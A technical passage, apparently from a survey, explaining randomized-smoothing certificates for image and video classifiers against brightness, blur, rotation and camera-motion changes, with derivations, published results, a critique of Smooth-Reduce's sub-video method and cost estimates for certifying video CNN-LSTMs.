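Let $f$ be the original network, called the base classifier, and let the random amount $\beta$ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The smoothed classifier is

$$g(V)=\arg\max_c\; P\bigl(f(T(V,\beta))=c\bigr).$$

Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability of the winning label and $p_B$ an upper bound on the probability of any other. Suppose also that the transformation composes, meaning that a change by $\theta$ followed by a change by $\beta$ equals a single change by $\theta+\beta$. Then $g$ returns the same label for every $\theta$ with

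$$|\theta| \;<\; \frac{\sigma}{2}\Bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Bigr).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) = 2.326$, because a normal variable stays below 2.326 standard deviations 99% of the time. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved this radius for noise added to every pixel. Fischer, Baader and Vechev extended it to transformation parameters such as angles in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020).

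Brightness shows where the formula comes from. Suppose pixels run from 0 to 1, $\sigma = 0.1$, and $f$ answers "archery" on 99% of the copies. In the worst case, $f$ is right whenever $\beta$ is below 0.233 and wrong above it. Brightening the clip by $b$ moves every copy towards the errors, so the share of correct answers falls to $\Phi(2.326 - b/0.1)$, which reaches one half at $b = 0.233$. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, no other arrangement of the errors makes this share fall faster. With $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the formula gives the same limit, $0.05\times(2.326+2.326) = 0.233$, or 59 grey levels.

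The argument depends only on the vote shares, not on weights, gates or the number of time steps, so it applies equally to a CNN-LSTM, a 3D CNN or a black-box classifier.

### Whose certificate it is, and how certain

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier $g$. The base classifier $f$ may misclassify 1% of the copies, and even the unaltered clip, without affecting the guarantee. Smoothing the VGG16-LSTM would therefore prove nothing about the network that Wu and Kwiatkowska tested. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy the vote, which means classifying many transformed copies for every prediction.

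Programs estimate the vote shares from a sample of copies. They use a small first batch to pick the candidate label, then count how often $f$ returns that label on a second batch of $n$ copies. A binomial calculation turns this count into a lower bound on $p_A$ that is wrong with probability at most $\alpha$ (0.001 in the table). Programs commonly set $p_B = 1-p_A$, which simplifies the radius to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, and abstain if $p_A$ is not above one half. Even a unanimous vote gives a lower bound of only $\alpha^{1/n}$, which limits the radius.

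| Copies | Lower bound on $p_A$ after a unanimous vote | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50 σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46 σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20 σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81 σ |

To establish $p_A = 0.99$ with 1,000 copies, at most one of them may disagree.

The probability $\alpha$ limits the chance that an unlucky draw of copies makes the estimate of $p_A$ too high. If the estimate is not too high, the certificate covers every shift in the range, including the one an attacker would choose. Certifying 1,000 clips at $\alpha = 0.001$ therefore produces at most one false certificate on average. NNV3's probabilistic mode differs in that its probability describes the share of inputs left uncovered.

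### One shift for the clip or one for each frame

When a transformation has several parameters, the radius limits their combined L2 norm. If the classifier draws a separate brightness shift for each of 16 frames, a certificate of 0.233 covers a shift of up to that size in a single frame. An equal shift $b$ in all 16 frames has the norm $\sqrt{16}\,b = 4b$, so the certificate covers it only if $b$ is at most 0.058. The table extends the comparison to other kinds of noise, for 16 colour frames of 224 by 224 pixels and with $f$ agreeing on 99% of the copies each time.

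| Random shift drawn | Free numbers | Equal brightening covered | In grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once for the clip | 1 | 0.233 | 59 |
| Once per frame | 16 | 0.058 | 15 |
| Once per frame and colour | 48 | 0.034 | 8.6 |
| For every pixel value | 2,408,448 | 0.00015 | 0.04 |

The third row shows the kind of noise needed against the coloured flicker attack. The last row covers ordinary pixel smoothing, which is nearly useless against brightening even when the network tolerates the noise very well.

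Smoothing is unnecessary when the whole clip shifts by the same whole number of brightness levels. Running the original network on all 119 clips, from 59 levels darker to 59 levels brighter, would show with certainty whether its prediction changes. With 16 separate shifts there are about $10^{33}$ clips, too many to run, so a vote over a random sample becomes attractive.

Two successive brightness shifts equal a single combined shift only if no pixel is clipped at the ends of its range. A pixel at 0.95 brightened by 0.1 is clipped to 1, and darkening it by 0.1 then gives 0.9 instead of 0.95. If a video has even one white pixel, any brightening causes clipping. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) certifies pure brightness changes without clipping, so its guarantee does not strictly cover an ordinary stored video in which some pixels have been clipped.

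Li and colleagues call transformations that compose "resolvable", and several others qualify. Two Gaussian blurs in a row equal one blur whose squared radius is the sum of their squared radii. A blur radius cannot be negative, so Li and colleagues draw it from an exponential distribution. At $p_A = 0.99$ this gives a certified radius of 3.9 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 for normal noise. Shifts by whole pixels compose if the program fills the edges by reflection, but not if it fills them with black. Contrast and brightness together need a correction, because a contrast change also stretches the random brightness shifts that follow it.

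### Rotations that do not add up

Interpolation blurs the picture at each rotation, so two rotations in a row do not exactly match one rotation by the combined angle. The smoothed classifier rotates a picture that may already have been rotated, so the formula for the radius does not apply directly.

Fischer and colleagues handle the discrepancy with a second vote inside the first. Let $T_\beta$ be rotation by $\beta$ with interpolation. They look for a number $E$ such that

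$$\bigl\|\,T_\beta(T_\gamma(x)) - T_{\beta+\gamma}(x)\,\bigr\|_2 \;\le\; E$$

for every permitted rotation $\gamma$ and nearly every random angle $\beta$. At each random angle, an inner classifier adds pixel noise and takes a vote. If its certified radius is at least $E$, it gives the twice-turned and once-turned pictures the same label, and the outer vote can proceed as though rotations composed. If the bound fails for a share $\rho$ of the random angles, the method subtracts $\rho$ from $p_A$ and adds it to $p_B$. They also darken the edges of the picture and blur it slightly, both of which make $E$ smaller.

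A deployed classifier receives the altered picture without access to the original. This hardly matters for brightness, because a certified range around the received clip also contains the original. Rotation is harder, because turning the picture back does not restore the original. Fischer and colleagues offer two methods for handling this. The first estimates $E$ on training images, and the estimate may fail for a small share of new ones. The second uses intervals to enclose every original that could have produced the received picture, then bounds the error over all of them. This gives a stronger guarantee but takes a lot of computation. They tested the first method on 100 handwritten digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 30°, and certified for 91 of them that the label was correct and the same as the original's.

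For rotation, TSS instead uses only pixel noise and covers the range of angles with a fine grid. The smoothed classifier has a certified L2 radius at each grid angle. The whole range is certified if every rotated picture's L2 distance to some grid picture is less than the smallest of these radii. Li and colleagues check this by measuring the distance at many angles between the grid angles. A Lipschitz constant bounds how much the distance can change between measurements. Like DeepG's constant, this constant is computed from the picture, not the network.

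The finer angles take little computation because the program only rotates the picture and doesn't classify it. For CIFAR-10, with 556 grid angles and 200 points in each interval, the distance calculation takes less than two seconds per image. The votes take longer because each grid angle requires classifying up to 10,000 noisy copies. TSS stops a vote as soon as the radius is large enough, and stops processing the image at the first angle that fails.

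### What smoothing certified on still images

Fischer and colleagues certified 85% of handwritten digits for rotations of up to 30° in either direction. On CIFAR-10 they certified 19% of images with 50 random angles and 25% with 200. They published these corrected results after fixing a bug in their program. On ImageNet they certified between 6% and 12%, depending on $E$, but they estimated the interpolation error from ten random rotations per image instead of bounding it. The ImageNet guarantees hold only against an attacker who also picks angles at random.

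Li and colleagues certified 63.6% on CIFAR-10 for the same range of angles. They were also the first to report certificates of this kind on standard ImageNet that hold against any choice of angle. The table gives their results on 500 ImageNet images. "Ordinary" is a network without special training, which correctly classifies 74.4% of the unaltered images.

| Change | Range | TSS, certified | TSS, under attack | Ordinary, under attack |
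|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast | ±40% each | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian blur | squared radius up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Rotation | ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Rotation and brightness | ±30°, ±20% | 26.8% | 36.8% | 21.2% |

Smoothing works well for brightness changes. The smoothed classifier is right on 72.2% of unaltered images, so random brightening lowers its accuracy by about two percentage points, and nearly all of its correct answers are certified. Part of the gain over the ordinary network comes from training on altered images rather than from the vote.

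The method works far less well for rotation. The pixel noise that covers the gaps between angles lowers accuracy on unaltered images to 46.2%, and the ordinary network withstands the rotation attacks about as often as the smoothed one. Halving the noise raises accuracy to 55.6%, but only 9.8% of images then receive a certificate.

*GSmooth* (2022) extended smoothing to more complex image transformations and matched TSS on simple ones such as blur and translation. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* argues that neither TSS nor the method of Fischer and colleagues can handle several geometric changes at once. The published TSS results are consistent with this, since they combine rotation with brightness and pixel noise but never with scaling.

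### A camera that moves

When a camera moves through a room, the new view can't be computed from a recorded frame without the depth of the scene. Hu and colleagues did the closest work to this case, publishing camera-motion smoothing and pixel-wise smoothing in 2023 and 2024. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) describes both as certifying visual perception against structured changes of the camera or the image.

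Hu and colleagues also contributed a benchmark to VNN-COMP, which Kaulen and colleagues describe. It uses MetaRoom, a collection of indoor scenes stored as dense point clouds, so a program can render the view from any nearby camera position. A classifier that receives only a recorded clip has no such model of the scene. The model avoids the problem with composition, because moving the camera by one centimetre and then by two is the same as moving it by three, provided that the program renders each view from the scene and not from the previous picture.

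The benchmark's networks sort single images of 32 by 56 pixels into 20 classes, with camera movements of, for example, 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025°. A one-degree turn is 4,000 times as large as that rotation, which shows how hard the problem is without smoothing. The limits were set for tools that propagate bounds, so they do not indicate how large a movement smoothing can certify. In 2026, Durand and colleagues still called robustness to camera motion an open problem and regarded statistical certificates as incomplete.

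### Smoothing a video classifier

*Smooth-Reduce* (Joshi, Pham and colleagues, 2022) applies smoothing to video classifiers and notes that nobody had reported standard smoothing certificates for them. The network is a 3D ResNeXt-101, a 3D CNN with about 86% accuracy on UCF101. The paper mentions CNN-LSTM hybrids but does not certify one. The perturbation set is an L2 ball around the pixels, so the certificates concern independent noise.

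Memory limited Joshi and colleagues to 1,000 copies per clip, with $\alpha = 0.001\%$. A unanimous vote then gives a radius of at most 2.27 σ. Their largest σ was 1. For 16 colour frames of 112 by 112 pixels with values from 0 to 1, a radius of 2.27 covers brightening every value by 0.003, less than one grey level. They describe the certified radii as low. Adding noise to video often made accuracy collapse, and they suspect that 3D CNNs are hard to train for noisy input.

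To improve the radii, they cut each clip into overlapping sub-videos of 64 or 128 frames, add noise to each and combine the predictions before the vote. This procedure is flawed because the algorithm draws fresh noise for each sub-video, while the proof requires noise on the clip itself, which overlapping sub-videos would share.

For example, suppose a linear classifier's decision boundary is at distance 1 from the clip. Averaging the classifier's scores over four identical copies with separate noise halves the noise and makes the vote more confident, so the formula gives a radius of 2, although the label changes at distance 1. Real sub-videos overlap only partly, so the error will usually be smaller, but the reported gains over standard smoothing are still not certificates for the original clip. The results for standard smoothing do not have this problem.

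The benchmark by Plinskiy and colleagues includes randomised smoothing among its ten defences, but their table has no row for it, and they report no certificates. Fischer and colleagues tested smoothing over a transformation on images and audio, and Li and colleagues tested it on images. No one appears to have published a smoothing certificate for brightness, rotation or camera motion in a video, for a CNN-LSTM or any other network.

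### The cost for a clip

The theory allows such a certificate, but whether it is practical depends on how many runs it would take. For flicker in 16 frames, 100,000 copies would require 1.6 million runs of the frame network. At 28 runs per second, the rate of Wu's gradient estimate on old hardware, this would take 16 hours. Using 1,000 copies would cut the time to under ten minutes but reduce the largest possible radius from 3.81 σ to 2.46 σ.

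A CNN-LSTM, unlike a 3D CNN, can save work here by reusing stored frame features, as in the exhaustive check of flicker. The program can round the random shifts to whole grey levels, and the rounded shifts still compose for whole-level changes. With $\sigma = 0.1$, rounding produces about 200 common versions of each frame. The frame network then needs roughly 3,300 runs for the clip, which take two minutes, before the LSTM processes 100,000 sequences.

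A fixed tilt takes more computation to certify. With the TSS method, every copy has 16 frames instead of one. The whole clip also moves four times as far in L2 as a single frame, since $\sqrt{16} = 4$, so the grid angles must be four times as close together. Together, these changes multiply the work by 64. Li and colleagues needed roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card, which would become 4 to 36 hours per clip if the network tolerates the same pixel noise.

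For a shaking camera with a separate angle in each frame, a grid is infeasible. The method of Fischer and colleagues could still draw 16 random angles at once, but the interpolation error would be a problem. On ImageNet they used an $E$ of about 1.2 for one picture, which grows to 4.8 for 16 frames with similar errors. With 2,500 noisy copies per angle, as in their experiments, the inner vote can certify at most about 2.7 standard deviations, so the pixel noise would need a standard deviation of 1.8, nearly twice the range from black to white. A network could in principle average much of that noise away over 16 similar frames, but the experience of Joshi and colleagues suggests that training one to do so would be difficult. Their largest noise was little more than half as strong.
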